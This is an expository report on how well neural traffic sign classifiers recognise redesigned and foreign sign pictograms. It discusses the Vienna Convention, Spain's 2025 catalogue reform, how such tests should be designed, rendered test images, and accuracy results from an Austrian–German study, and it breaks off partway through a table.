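# Robustness of traffic sign recognition to redesigned and foreign signs

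## Sign designs, sign classifiers and what a redesign changes

Traffic sign recognition is the task of finding road signs in a car's camera images and identifying what each sign means. The car can use the result to control its speed or show it to the driver on the instrument panel. The software learns from example images, which show signs as they looked when and where they were photographed, but sign designs change. Austria's warning for a pedestrian crossing, for example, shows a person on a zebra crossing inside a triangle with a red border. The designer Stefan Egger has proposed a new drawing with a bolder zebra crossing in the same triangle. A driver would understand either version at a glance, but software trained only on the first might mistake the second for a different warning.

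Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) found in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* that their models performed poorly on pictogram designs absent from the training images. They also write that a person who knows only Austrian signs will understand a German one immediately. They did not test drivers, so this claim rests on everyday experience. It is hard to doubt for most signs, but comparisons of software with "what a driver would do" usually assume how the driver would perform.

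### From the camera picture to the name of a sign

Recognition usually has two stages. A detector searches the whole video frame for signs, and the program cuts out a small image, called a crop, around each one. A traffic sign classifier then predicts the sign's class from the crop. A class is one traffic message, such as "no trucks", however the sign is drawn. The pictogram is the symbol inside the sign, here the truck, and doesn't include the outer shape, border or background. A design is one complete set of drawings for the classes, such as the current German signs.

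Either stage can fail without the other. Maletzky and colleagues left detection out of their experiments because a new pictogram doesn't change a sign's shape and general look, which they suspect detectors mainly rely on. Their hypothesis seems sensible for a redesign that changes only pictograms. It is much weaker when the border, background or shape changes too, as can easily happen between countries. A test on ready-made crops then misses detection failures, because whoever prepared the crops has already located the signs.

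The classifier itself is nowadays a neural network, which is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Its developer fixes a list of $K$ classes, collects crops of signs and labels each crop with its class. The crops are small: the two networks that Maletzky and colleagues trained take images of 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels. For each crop the network computes $K$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one for each class on the list, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

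$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network is trained by repeatedly showing it labelled crops and adjusting its weights slightly each time to reduce $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the share it gives the correct class $y$. After training, the program reports the class with the largest share.

Nothing in this procedure refers to what a sign means. Any visual detail that separates the $K$ classes in the training images will bring $-\log p_y$ down, whether or not a person would consider it important. If thin stripes at the foot of the triangle happen to separate "pedestrian crossing" from every other warning on the list, the weights may come to depend on thin stripes, and then a drawing with thick stripes is a problem. (Or it isn't. The formula doesn't settle this, which is why people have to run tests.)

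The shares also add up to 1 over the list. A basic classifier has no output for "none of these", so it gives every crop a name from the list, even a crop of a sign that didn't exist when the developer wrote the list. Developers can add a rule that discards an answer when the largest share is low. That helps only if the share drops on unfamiliar drawings, and training doesn't guarantee that it will.

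### What a high test score covers

Developers test a classifier on labelled images kept out of training, and usually report total accuracy, the share of all test images classified correctly. For a long time the standard test was the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of small crops from German traffic scenes in 43 classes. The best GTSRB result that Maletzky and colleagues cited in 2021 was 99.66%, or about one mistake in 300 images, from a network by Li and Wang. Maletzky and colleagues describe neural networks as near-human or better than human on benchmarks of this sort. By 2021 GTSRB was more or less over as a contest, although researchers went on using its images for other experiments.

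A score like that is a precise answer to a narrow question. Write $P$ for the process that produced the images: certain roads, certain cameras and, for GTSRB, German signs. Test accuracy then estimates

$$A_P = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[f(x)=y\right]$$

which is the chance that the classifier $f$ gives the right class $y$ for an image $x$ drawn from the same process. The estimate can be very good. With 10,000 independent test images and an accuracy of 99.66%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9966 \times 0.0034 / 10000}$, or about 0.06 percentage points. But more images from $P$ only sharpen the estimate of $A_P$. If the classifier will meet images from another process $Q$, where the signs carry other drawings, then $A_Q$ could be 99% or 40% and the benchmark score would look exactly the same.

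Domain shift is any systematic difference between training and test images, whether in the signs, the cameras or the surroundings. For redesigned and foreign signs, the relevant kind is an unseen design, meaning one that does not appear in the classifier's training images.

### Why one message has several drawings

Most of the variation between countries is legal, and a treaty regulates it. The *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, sets out a common system in which each category of sign has a characteristic shape and colours, and signs use symbols rather than words wherever possible. A country that joins promises not to use any other sign for a message the treaty already covers.

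Article 8 of the treaty lets a country modify the prescribed symbols if it considers this necessary, as long as the changes "shall not alter their essential characteristics". A person still recognizes a truck drawn with a longer cab and one wheel fewer, but nobody can tell in advance which characteristics are essential to a classifier. Where the treaty has no sign for a message, a country may invent one that fits the system. Where the treaty offers alternatives, each country picks one and uses it throughout its territory. The Finnish government's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen om godkännande och sättande i kraft av ändringar* (2025), a draft bill on changes to the treaty, explains that these exceptions exist so that as many states as possible will join.

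The best-known alternative is for warning signs, which can follow model Aa, a triangle with a red border, or model Ab, a yellow square standing on its corner with a black border. According to the United Nations' status list for the *Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, which counts 75 parties, Chile is the only one on record as having chosen Ab. Warning signs therefore mostly have the same shape and border across the parties, but the pictogram varies, and sometimes the background does too (Sweden's triangles are yellow inside).

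Countries can also opt out of individual signs by entering a reservation. Germany has done so for the design of its bus stop sign and of the sign that prohibits motor vehicles with trailers. Finland has reserved the right to put a red diagonal bar across signs that prohibit particular kinds of vehicle, as the Finnish government notes in the same draft bill. So a "no trucks" sign may have a bar across its pictogram in one country and no bar in another, under the same treaty.

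Signs differ more in countries that are not party to the treaty, including China and the United States. Chinese warning signs are triangles, as in Europe, but yellow with a black border, so a European classifier has been trained on the same outline but different colours and often a different pictogram. American warning signs are yellow diamonds with a black border, and American signs generally rely more on words. Canada and Australia largely follow the American manual, and ten countries in southern Africa share their own standard.

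Some of these cases are harder for a tester than others. Going from Austrian to German signs mostly changes the pictograms inside the same red borders, while going from German to Chinese signs changes the pictogram, border and background together. If accuracy falls in the second case, the overall figure alone doesn't show which of the three changes caused the drop.

### Spain's new catalogue

A classifier can run into an unseen design without leaving home. On 10 June 2025 the Spanish government approved a new official catalogue of signs and road markings, as the Ministerio del Interior announced in *El Gobierno aprueba la actualización del catálogo oficial de señales de tráfico* (2025). It replaced a system from 2003 and took legal effect on 1 July 2025, three weeks after approval. (Spain signed the Vienna Convention in 1968 and never ratified it, but the ministry presents the reform as in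 line with the treaty.)

The reform redraws some signs, adds new ones and abolishes others, and each change affects an existing classifier differently. It modernises pictograms, including the railway and bicycle symbols, and removes what the ministry calls gender connotations from the symbols, which presumably means new human figures. The redrawn signs keep their classes, so an old classifier can still label them correctly. The new signs include some for personal mobility vehicles such as electric scooters. An old classifier has no class for these and will misclassify them. It also still has classes for the abolished signs, and could assign a redrawn sign to one of them.

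A test that combines redrawn signs with new ones produces a score that is hard to use. It mixes failures that are evidence about robustness, such as misclassifying a redrawn bicycle, with failures that show only that the classifier's list of signs is out of date, such as misclassifying a scooter sign.

The ministry adds that the designers of the new pictograms looked at signs with the same meaning abroad and at signs already in use in Spain. Some of the new drawings therefore stood on Spanish roads before July 2025 without official status, and a training set of Spanish photographs may contain a few of them. Researchers would have to check a classifier's training data before calling the 2025 designs unseen.

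The signs on the road change much more slowly than the law. Authorities are to replace old signs gradually, as they wear out, which saves money and administrative work. Only the abolished signs had a deadline, which required their removal within a year, by 1 July 2026. Old and new designs for the same message will therefore stand along the same roads for years. For learner drivers, the ministry allowed at least three months before the new signs could appear in theory exams, so that publishers could update the manuals.

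This slow mixing has an awkward effect on test scores. Suppose a classifier gets 99.66% of the old drawings right and only 60% of the new ones (the second figure is invented). If new drawings make up a share $s$ of the signs a car meets, its accuracy on the road is

$$A(s) = (1-s)\cdot 0.9966 + s \cdot 0.60$$

Overall accuracy is 99.3% when one sign in a hundred is new and 95.7% when one in ten is, although the classifier is equally bad at the new drawings in both cases. Accuracy on a sample of ordinary street images taken soon after a reform will look reassuring almost regardless of how the classifier handles the redesign, so a useful test has to score the new drawings separately.

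Spain amended the same traffic regulation again through the Ministerio de la Presidencia's *Real Decreto 518/2026* (2026), published in June 2026. Its preamble covers the conduct and protection of road users, such as compulsory gloves for motorcyclists and rules for cycling in towns. It does not list redrawing the sign catalogue as an aim, though it mentions that towns may have to adapt some of their signs. More changes to the catalogue could come quickly, because the 2025 reform lets the interior and transport ministries modify, add or remove signs by joint order.

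### Redesigns elsewhere

Several countries besides Spain are changing their signs. Finland introduced new signs with its 2020 road traffic act, and The Nomad Today, a Finnish news site, reported a ten-year transition period for most of them, so old and new signs should coexist until about 2030. The sign for automated traffic control changed from yellow to blue. In Poland, Tokarz (2026), in *Nowe znaki pojawią się na polskich ulicach. Piktogramy zamiast ścian tekstu*, reports a reform that is meant to simplify signs and replace blocks of text with pictograms. Belgium will start using new signs in 2027, along with changed rules for drivers and pedestrians, according to Uçar (2026), in *Yollara yeni levhalar dikildi*. The rule changes suggest that Belgium's new signs are more likely to be new classes than redesigns of existing ones, but this is a guess.

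The largest change is an amendment to the treaty itself, which Lithuania and Luxembourg proposed and the United Nations circulated in May 2025 in *Proposal of Amendments to the Convention* (2025). An amendment passes unless at least a third of the parties object or ask for a conference within twelve months. That threshold was 25 of the 75 parties. Two rejected the amendment, and it entered into force on 12 November 2026 for everyone except Chile and the Netherlands, according to the United Nations' *Acceptation d'amendements à la Convention* (2026).

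The new text replaces the old one entirely. According to the Finnish parliament's transport committee (Kommunikationsutskottet's *Betänkande KoUB 2/2026 rd* (2026)), it also updates how the signs look, to make them as clear and uniform as possible in international traffic. According to the Finnish government's draft bill, the new drawings come from an expert group that began work in 2014, and automation also requires road authorities to use internationally uniform signs. The new text drops some of the old alternative designs. *Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, a post on the forum of the mapping project OpenStreetMap, lists two. The round stop sign with a triangle inside it has been removed, leaving only the red octagon, and so has the mandatory sign with a red rim, leaving only the blue disc.

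Chile's letter of rejection, which the United Nations circulated as *Chile* (2025), describes particular drawings. On one priority sign the two arrows used to differ in thickness, and the amendment makes them equally wide. Chile objects that the thicker arrow helps drivers see who has to give way. The amendment changes little besides the pictogram here, and the change is tiny at the resolution classifiers use. If an arrow takes up a tenth of the width of a 48-pixel crop, it is roughly five pixels wide, and making it a third thinner removes less than two of them. Whether that affects a given classifier has to be tested. Chile also objects to a change to a sign prohibiting certain vehicles, where the amendment merges the weight limit into the symbol. The result could count as a new drawing of an old class or as a new class, and a tester has to decide which before computing any score.

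More uniform rules should eventually reduce the number of designs a classifier has to recognize. In the short run they increase it, because each country that adapts its signs will have both old and new designs on its roads for years. Some differences will also remain. In the United Nations notice *Finland* (2026), Finland accepted the amendment but reserved the right to choose the text colour on the additional panels below signs. Finland may have little left to redraw, since its government says that most Finnish signs already matched the new drawings.

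### A new drawing compared with bad weather

Researchers have studied other domain shifts in far more detail than changes of sign design, and Maletzky and colleagues list much of this work. Geirhos and colleagues showed that image classifiers trained on images without noise have great difficulty with mild noise, which people handle well. Dodge and colleagues found similar weaknesses with blur and heavy image compression, and Azulay and colleagues found them with small shifts and changes of size. Berghoff and colleagues ran such tests on classifiers trained on GTSRB. IceVisionSet, a Russian collection of traffic scenes, was recorded entirely in winter. Maletzky and colleagues found no systematic comparison of how well machines read different sign designs.

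Results on noise and weather don't carry over directly to redesigns. Fog, distance and dirt remove information from the image, which also hinders human drivers, though less. A redesign removes no information, and the new sign may be perfectly sharp and may well be easier for people to read. Rain also affects every class of sign, whereas a redesign affects only the redrawn classes, possibly a handful. The standard protection against bad weather is to blur, darken and speckle the training images, which produces thousands of damaged copies of the old design but no examples of the new one.

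A classifier may do poorly on a new sign design because the design is hard to classify or only because it is unfamiliar. If the design is hard, for instance because two of its pictograms look alike at a distance, accuracy stays low even after training on it. Telling the two causes apart requires training a classifier on the new design and testing it on that design.

On real roads, other conditions also change along with the sign design. Testing a German classifier on Chinese photographs changes the signs, the cameras, the streets and possibly the typical weather, so a drop in accuracy from 99% to 80% can't be attributed entirely to the drawings. Maletzky and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the images in each design exactly the same rain, noise and blur, so that only the pictograms differed. Photographs don't allow that control, even within one country. In Spain, the new drawings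 are on clean, unfaded panels, while many of the old drawings have been in the sun for years. A direct comparison along a Spanish road would therefore make the new drawings seem easier to recognize than they are. Matching the signs by age would help, but authorities now presumably put up only the new drawings, so old-design panels in fresh condition will get harder to find every year.

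## Preparing a test on a design the classifier has not seen

Testing a classifier on an unseen design requires working out which old sign corresponds to which new one, then collecting images of the new signs. The matching needs care because a wrongly matched sign is scored as a classifier error.

### Matching the classes

Official code numbers are a poor basis for matching signs. According to the Ministerio del Interior, Spain's 2025 reform changed the drawings of some existing signs and the codes of others, so a sign can have a new code but keep its old drawing. A tester should instead match signs by meaning, which the revised regulation lists in an annex along with each sign's shape, colour, design and dimensions.

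The name of a sign is also an unreliable guide to what it looks like. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, needed a table describing 400 sign labels from a worldwide collection of street photographs, with five entries per label: shape, border colour, background colour, pictogram and text. They drafted it by rule from the label names, assuming that signs follow the Vienna Convention. Then they compared each label with up to eight photographs of it, and had to correct 728 of the 2,000 entries. Typical errors involved the yellow diamonds and white rectangular plates of the Americas and Australia. (Names would presumably do better between two European designs.)

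Only 30 of those corrections concerned the pictogram, but this low number doesn't mean that few symbols were redrawn. The pictogram entry records what the symbol depicts, and Ngo and colleagues merged different drawings of the same symbol, so a truck with a new outline counts as unchanged. A tester preparing for a redesign therefore has to compare the two official drawings part by part, ideally alongside a few photographs of the sign on the road.

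Each pair then falls into one of five kinds:

| Kind of pair | Example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Same drawing | A sign that the reform only renumbered | Score it separately, as a control |
| Redrawn symbol | A zebra crossing with thin stripes, then with bold ones | Include it |
| Part added or removed | A motorcycle with a rider, then without one | Include it and note which part changed |
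| Direction reversed | A vehicle facing left, then right | Include it if the message is the same |
| No counterpart | Spain's new signs for electric scooters | Keep it out of the accuracy score |

Signs with the same drawing in both designs need a separate score because correct results on them can hide failures on the redrawn signs. Maletzky and colleagues left out classes with no proposed new drawing because they expected that copying the current drawings into the new set would add many identical pictograms and bias the comparison.

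"Redrawn" covers changes of very different sizes. Spain has replaced the old steam train at railway crossings with a modern image, according to Murcia Today's *New questions and road signs shake up DGT theory test this October* (2025). That is a far bigger change than thicker stripes on a zebra crossing. A pair can also belong to several kinds at once. For example, the same redesign might remove a motorcycle's rider and turn the motorcycle to face the other way. If a tester records only one of these changes, they can't later find out which of them mattered.

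Developers of image classifiers often add mirrored copies of their training images. If they did so here, the classifier has already seen every vehicle facing both ways, so a reversed motorcycle is not really new to it. Ngo and colleagues avoided mirroring because left and right carry meaning on signs, such as those for left and right bends. Where reversing the drawing changes the message, the two signs belong to different classes and the tester shouldn't pair them.

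Whoever prepares the test also has to decide which numbers to print on the signs. One class used by Maletzky and colleagues is the sign that prohibits vehicles above a certain weight per axle. Their Austrian drawings show 2.4 tonnes and their German one shows 8, so the Austrian and German versions differ in text as well as style. Printing the same number on all of them would have removed a difference unrelated to the redesign.

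### Classes without a counterpart

New signs that belong to none of the classifier's classes are left out of the accuracy score. They are still worth testing separately, to record which class the classifier assigns to each sign and with what confidence, because a scooter sign classified as a speed limit with a confidence of 0.99 could affect how a car drives.

An old class may have no counterpart in the new design. There is then no new sign to test for that class, but it should stay on the classifier's list of possible answers. If it were removed, the classifier could no longer mistake a redrawn sign for the abolished one, and the test would be easier than recognizing signs on the road.

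If a drawing is missing, a tester can also make it. Egger, who designed the proposed Austrian pictograms, gave Maletzky and colleagues 37 of them. They excluded seven mandatory and four informational signs, which mostly concern pedestrians and cyclists, and two prohibition signs whose current Austrian versions were missing from the official web page. This left 24 classes, made up of 18 prohibitions and six warnings. Four of these do not exist in Germany.

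Dropping the four missing signs would have shrunk the whole comparison, so Maletzky and colleagues made substitutes. They assembled the German "no trailers" sign and the truck weight limit from parts of other German pictograms. For the cyclist crossing they used the German warning for cyclists, which has a slightly different meaning. The warning about wrong-way drivers is specific to Austria, so they copied the current Austrian drawing.

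This is defensible if the aim is to compare drawing styles across a fixed set of messages. To find out how well an Austrian classifier will work in Germany, it would be better to leave the four classes out, since those signs don't appear on German roads.

### From 14 crops to 756,000 images

Maletzky and colleagues had to make their own images, because no photographs of the proposed pictograms existed. They cut 14 crops, each with one sign, from high-resolution photographs of traffic scenes taken on Austrian motorways in 2014. Seven show a round prohibition sign and seven a triangular warning sign, all with red borders. They analysed the colours and perspective of each crop to get the settings for a program that replaces the pictogram with any other at the right angle and in the right shades.

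They then mirrored every crop, which doubled the set to 14 round and 14 triangular crops. They did this before adding the new pictograms, so mirroring reversed the background, the tilt of the sign and the direction of the light, but not the pictograms.

Next, the program put each of the 18 prohibition pictograms into each round crop and each of the six warning pictograms into each triangular crop. This produced 336 clean 64 × 64 pixel images per design, 14 for each class.

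The last step was to degrade them. For each new image, the program picked one of ten disturbances, such as noise, blur or a rain pattern. It then shrank the image and enlarged it again, which leaves the size unchanged but makes the picture coarser, as if the sign were further away. There are five levels of coarseness, and each clean image yielded 50 degraded versions per level, or 250 in total. The levels control only the shrinking, so an image at level 5 is coarser than one at level 1 but doesn't have heavier rain. The count for one design is

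$$(14 \times 18 + 14 \times 6) \times 250 = 336 \times 250 = 84{,}000$$

With three designs (current Austrian, proposed Austrian and current German), this comes to 252,000 images. Maletzky and colleagues ran the whole process three times, with new random degradation each time to average out chance effects, producing 756,000 images. All of them are based on the same 14 signs beside Austrian motorways.

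### Why every drawing gets the same rain

Within each run the three designs share their degradation, so if the current Austrian truck has a streak of rain across its cab, the German truck has it too. To see what this achieves, call one combination of crop, orientation and degradation a setting. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the classifier is right about the old drawing in setting $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $b_i$ be the same for the new drawing. Over $n$ settings, the loss of accuracy is

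$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i)$$

Within each term, the classifier, photograph, angle, light and rain are the same for $a_i$ and $b_i$, so any difference between them must come from the drawing.

Much of this protection would survive if each design got its own random rain from the same recipe, because the differences would average out over thousands of images. The statistical gain from exact pairing can be small. If a classifier gets 95 old drawings and 60 new ones right across 100 settings, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 percentage points with independent degradation and about 4.8 at best with paired images. Pairing helps more when the test must detect a half-point difference between two high accuracies, as when each design has a classifier trained on it.

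A tester can compare the two images side by side for any failure. If the old drawing is still legible at that resolution and the new one is not, the new drawing is hard to read. If both are clear, the classifier probably failed just because it was not trained on the new drawing.

### Splitting by source photograph

A classifier needs separate images for training, for validation (choosing the best version during training) and for the final test. Splitting all 84,000 images at random would be the simplest method but a bad mistake, because each clean image has 250 degraded versions. If a seventh of the images went into the test, every test image would have more than 200 other versions of the same clean image in the training set, with the same drawing at the same angle in front of the same trees.

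This would inflate the score on the familiar design most, because the classifier would have trained on nearly the same pictures. The score on the unseen design would rise less, since only the surroundings would be familiar. The gap between the scores would probably be too large, and the tester would blame the new drawings for it.

Maletzky and colleagues divided the source crops instead. They put ten of the 14 into the training set and one round and one triangular crop into each of the validation and test sets. Each mirror image stayed in the same set as its original, and they used the same division for all designs. The round test crop and its mirror image yield 2 × 18 × 250 = 9,000 images and the triangular one 2 × 6 × 250 = 3,000, so the test set contains 12,000 images per design and run, or 500 per class.

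Training and test data can also overlap when the images are real photographs. The training images of GTSRB, the German benchmark, come in tracks of 30 pictures of one physical sign, according to the benchmark's page, *GTSRB dataset*. Anyone who sets aside some of these images for testing has to keep each track entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. With rendered scenes, the two sets should not share background pictures or surface textures.

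### Weak points of the Austrian and German images

The four German signs that Maletzky and colleagues made or borrowed account for a sixth of the images in every test on the German design. The wrong-way sign is copied from the current Austrian design, so a classifier trained on that design has already seen it. It is new to a classifier trained on the proposed Austrian design only if the two Austrian versions differ. The copied sign has little effect on total accuracy. For example, if total accuracy is 80% and the copied class scores 100%, the other 23 classes average 79.1%. However, the individual results for the four made or borrowed classes are not evidence about real German signs. None of this affects the comparison between the current and the proposed Austrian design.

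The use of a single test crop per class is more serious. All 500 test images of a class show one sign in one photograph, or its mirror image, and the three runs used the same division, so repeating them added no new photographs. Suppose a test uses $k$ source crops per class with $m$ images from each. The standard error of a per-class accuracy is then roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{km}}$$

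where $\sigma_P$ is how much the accuracy varies from one source crop to another and $\sigma_W$ is the variation between images from the same crop. More degraded copies shrink only the part with $\sigma_W$. If accuracy varied by 8 points between crops (an invented figure) and averaged 60%, then 500 images from one crop would give a standard error of about 8.3 points, and 50 images from each of ten crops would give 3.3 points. The number of images is 500 either way.

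Comparing designs on the same crop cancels some of this variation, because an awkward angle affects both drawings, but not the part that depends on the drawing, such as a shadow that falls on the new truck's trailer but misses the old one's. Small per-class differences in this experiment are therefore weak evidence, while a class that collapses almost completely is unlikely to be an accident of one photograph. Anyone repeating the experiment should collect more source photographs before making more copies.

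Maletzky and colleagues left some conditions out of their test images. They simulated distance only by coarsening the images, without extra rotation or perspective distortion. They also mention that the reflective foil on signs can make bright areas seem to grow and cover thin dark parts nearby, but their images don't include this effect. Because they changed only the pictograms, the German symbols sit inside Austrian borders. This is right for isolating the pictogram, but it leaves out any difference in the borders.

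The images were meant to be difficult enough to bring out subtle differences between the designs, not to be photorealistic. The accuracy figures can show which design or class does worse than another under the same conditions, but they are not estimates of how often a car would misread a sign.

### Replacing the sign in existing photographs

Other researchers have made rendered signs mainly as training material, but the same methods can produce test images. The simplest is to paste official drawings into unrelated photographs. *Effortless Deep Training for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) describes how to do this for detectors. A program places templates at random on arbitrary natural images and blends them in to reduce the difference in appearance. A follow-up, *Deep Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Without Target Domain Real Images* (2020), applied the idea to recognition as well. Pasting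 requires no photographs from the country in question. However, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synset Signset Germany* that networks can learn to rely on the edges of the insertion, and that pasted signs without dirt or wear are too easy.

Horn and Houben (2020), in *Fully Automated Traffic Sign Substitution in Real-World Images for Large-Scale Data Augmentation*, produced images closer to real ones by replacing the sign in an existing photograph. They trained a CycleGAN, a neural network system that learns to translate between two kinds of picture without matched examples, on real sign photographs and "cartoons" (flat icons on a plain coloured background). After training, the cartoon's background colour carries information about the lighting and motion blur in the original photograph.

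To replace a sign, their program first translates the photograph into a cartoon. It separates the sign from the plain background by colour and works out the sign's tilt by matching points on it to points on an upright icon of the same class. The program then tilts the new icon to match, places it on the cartoon's background and translates the result back into a realistic picture. Finally, it cuts out the new sign and pastes it into the original photograph with softened edges.

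The process is automatic, so a tester could use hundreds of source photographs instead of 14. The main restriction is that the old and new signs must have the same outer shape, so the method can't turn a German triangle into an American diamond. Even when both signs are round, changing from blue to white upsets the lighting. Very small crops also come out badly. Another concern for testing a redesign is that a neural network redraws the pictogram when it converts the cartoon back into a realistic picture. Horn and Houben report that signs often come out somewhat deformed in the cartoons. If the conversion back causes similar deformation, the test images no longer show the official drawing.

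Horn and Houben checked how realistic the generated signs were by training a classifier on them and testing it on real GTSRB photographs. They chose an older kind of classifier, a support vector machine that used edge measurements, because a neural network might adapt to quirks of the generated images and skew the comparison. Trained on real photographs, it classified 88.0% of the test images correctly. Trained on generated images, it classified 81.2% correctly with 449 images per class and 84.7% with 5,000, so the generated signs were usable but not equivalent to real photographs.

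Their other check resembles a redesign more closely. They removed one class from the CycleGAN's training, generated images of it from its icon alone and used these in place of the real ones to train the classifier. They did this for three classes in turn:

| Class | Accuracy on real signs after training on real images | After training on 449 generated images |
|---|---|---|
| No trucks | 97.2% | 100% |
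| Slippery road | 67.1% | 94.7% |
| Pass right | 95.9% | 88.5% |

The generated images of "no trucks" probably beat the real ones because they were more varied. There were only 210 real images, which at 30 pictures per physical sign may show as few as seven different signs, while the generated images took their surroundings from many more. For "pass right", which had 1,020 real images, the real ones did better. The method can evidently produce recognizable pictures of a sign the generator was not trained on. A high score here shows that the images are good for training, but a test set has to meet a stricter standard.

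### Rendering the whole scene

Sielemann and colleagues generated entire scenes by computer for *Synset Signset Germany*, a dataset they first presented at a conference in 2024. It has 500 images for each of 211 German sign classes, 105,500 in all, and includes signs that Germany introduced only in 2020.

In *Synthetische Daten, die die Realität ersetzen können*, Sielemann, Wolf and colleagues describe how they took clean drawings from Wikipedia's overview of German signs, faded the colours and added random masks for dirt, scratches and old stickers. A generative network then turned each marked-up drawing into a worn surface. To train it, the team photographed more than 200 discarded signs at the civil engineering department in Karlsruhe. The network learned from small patches rather than whole signs, so it can add wear to shapes and drawings that were not among its examples, which makes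 the method attractive for testing a redesign.

The program mounts the finished sign on a pole, sometimes with other signs above or below it, and surrounds it with one of 327 panoramic backgrounds, which also supply the light. In three quarters of the images it adds a tree that may cast a shadow. It varies the camera angle and simulates exposure errors, lens blur, motion blur and noise. It stores its random choices with each image. The data record by Sielemann, Wolf and colleagues (2025), also titled *Synset Signset Germany*, provides everything under an open licence. The wear network can't handle grey areas on signs because it uses grey to mark dirt. The reflective foil is another known gap.

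To check realism, Sielemann and colleagues trained the same type of neural network on different datasets and tested each trained network on the other datasets, using the 43 classes of GTSRB. They included CATERED, an older set of rendered German signs from a driving simulator.

| Training images | Accuracy on real GTSRB photographs | Accuracy on rendered Synset images |
|---|---|---|
| Synset (rendered) | 98.3% | 99.5% |
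| GTSRB (real) | 99.9% | 89.4% |
| CATERED (rendered) | 76.4% | 50.0% |

Synset's images are nearly as good as real ones for training and far better than CATERED's. Testers, however, usually have a classifier trained on real photographs and want to test it on rendered images. In that case, accuracy falls from 99.9% to 89.4%, although the classes are the same. Sielemann and colleagues take this to mean that their images are harder than GTSRB's, which is plausible given the range of angles and lighting. Some of the loss could also come from the sign drawings, since GTSRB dates from 2011 and the Wikipedia overview covers signs from 2017 onwards. The rendering software also affects accuracy, which was 87.4% when a faster program rendered the images.

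A tester should therefore render the old design as well as the new one. Suppose this classifier scored 70% on rendered images of a new design (an invented figure). That would be almost 30 points below its score on real photographs, but about 19 points below its score on the old design rendered in the same way. Only the 19-point difference can be attributed to the redesign, and only if rendering makes the old and new designs harder to recognise to about the same degree.

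In later work the team produced six versions of a dataset with the same sequence of signs, down to the individual scratches, varying only the viewing angle and whether the background suits the sign. This is the same idea as giving every drawing the same rain, and a tester could in principle keep the scene fixed and swap the drawing instead. Sielemann and colleagues consider the remaining gap to reality small enough for training, but they are cautious about using their images for tests. A test would require knowing how results on rendered images translate into results on real ones, which they say still needs a lot of research.

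### Rendering now or waiting for photographs

Real photographs avoid the translation problem and include effects that nobody thought to simulate, such as glare from the sign's reflective foil. If glare hides thin lines, it will obscure some drawings more than others, and a rendered test without glare could favour the wrong design.

Photographs of a new design become available only after the design is official and the signs are on the road. In a gradual replacement like Spain's, common signs will appear in new street images long before rare ones, and some classes may have only a handful of examples for years. A test on rendered images can run while the design is still a proposal and the designer can still change a pictogram. It can also include as many images of the rarest sign as of the most common one.

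It makes sense to test on rendered images first and to treat the result as a list of classes that are likely to fail, not as a forecast of accuracy on the road. A modest set of real photographs can then check that list before the signs on the road change. The Karlsruhe team photographed old signs after they came down, and a road authority could similarly lend out new panels before they go up. Testing the old and new versions of 20 signs would require 40 panels. Mounting each pair in turn on the same pole and photographing both from the same distances within a few minutes would keep the light and background nearly the same. It would be sensible to include a few classes that passed the rendered test, because otherwise the photographs could reveal false alarms but not failures that the rendered test missed.

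## What happened in the Austrian and German test

The better of the two networks that Maletzky and colleagues trained misclassified roughly one in 80 or 90 images of familiar signs, but between one in six and one in four images of an unseen design. Most of the mistakes on unseen designs were in a few classes. In every direction of transfer with published class scores, more than half of the classes were little affected.

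### Training 108 classifiers

The test used two networks. The one by Li and Wang, which held the GTSRB record that Maletzky and colleagues cited, scored better. The other was a small, 20-layer version of ResNet, a widely used type of image network. The researchers trained each network separately on the current Austrian, the proposed new Austrian and the current German design. For each design they trained it six times, once for each of the five levels of coarseness and once with all levels together. That makes 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 classifiers, or 108 over three runs. All the scores below are averages over the three runs.

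A classifier went through its training images 60 times, and its accuracy levelled off before the tenth pass. Maletzky and colleagues kept the weights from the pass with the lowest loss on the validation images. Those images showed the design used in training, so the weights weren't selected for how well they worked on other designs.

Each of these classifiers learned only one design per class. Maletzky and colleagues chose this because it shows the differences more clearly. They note that driver assistance systems usually learn from signs of many countries, so these scores come from unusually narrow classifiers.

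### Total accuracy

These are the results for the classifiers trained on all levels of coarseness:

| Trained on | Tested on | Li-Wang network | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | Current Austrian | 98.89% | 98.48% |
| New Austrian | New Austrian | 98.68% | 98.45% |
| German | German | 98.85% | 98.23% |
| Current Austrian | German | 83.94% | 80.43% |
| German | Current Austrian | 82.03% | 77.26% |
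| Current Austrian | New Austrian | 80.18% | 77.76% |
| German | New Austrian | 77.35% | 72.82% |
| New Austrian | German | 75.33% | 74.24% |

The Li-Wang network's accuracy fell by 15 to 23 percentage points on an unseen design. It made 14 to 20 times as many mistakes as on familiar signs, where its error rate was very low. The three test sets differed only in their drawings, so the drawings caused the drop.

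An Austrian classifier correctly classified 83.94% of the German signs but only 80.18% of the redesigned Austrian ones. At least for these drawings, a manufacturer has more reason to worry about a domestic redesign than about foreign signs.

ResNet showed the same overall pattern, with somewhat lower scores. The two networks scored within 0.7 points of each other on familiar signs but 1 to 5 points apart on unseen designs. A benchmark on familiar signs is therefore a poor guide to how much two networks' scores will differ after a redesign.

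The table has no results for classifiers trained on the new Austrian design and tested on the current one, because Maletzky and colleagues considered this case unrealistic and did not test it. It seems realistic enough if someone retrains a classifier on the new drawings alone, since the old panels would stay on the road for years. Nobody knows how well such a classifier would recognize the old panels.

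### Sharper images did not help

If the new drawings were simply hard to make out, the classifiers should have done better on them when the images were sharp. The classifiers trained and tested on a single level of coarseness allow a check. Level 1 is the sharpest, and the figures are for the Li-Wang network on unseen designs:

| Trained on → tested on | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean of the five | Trained on all levels |
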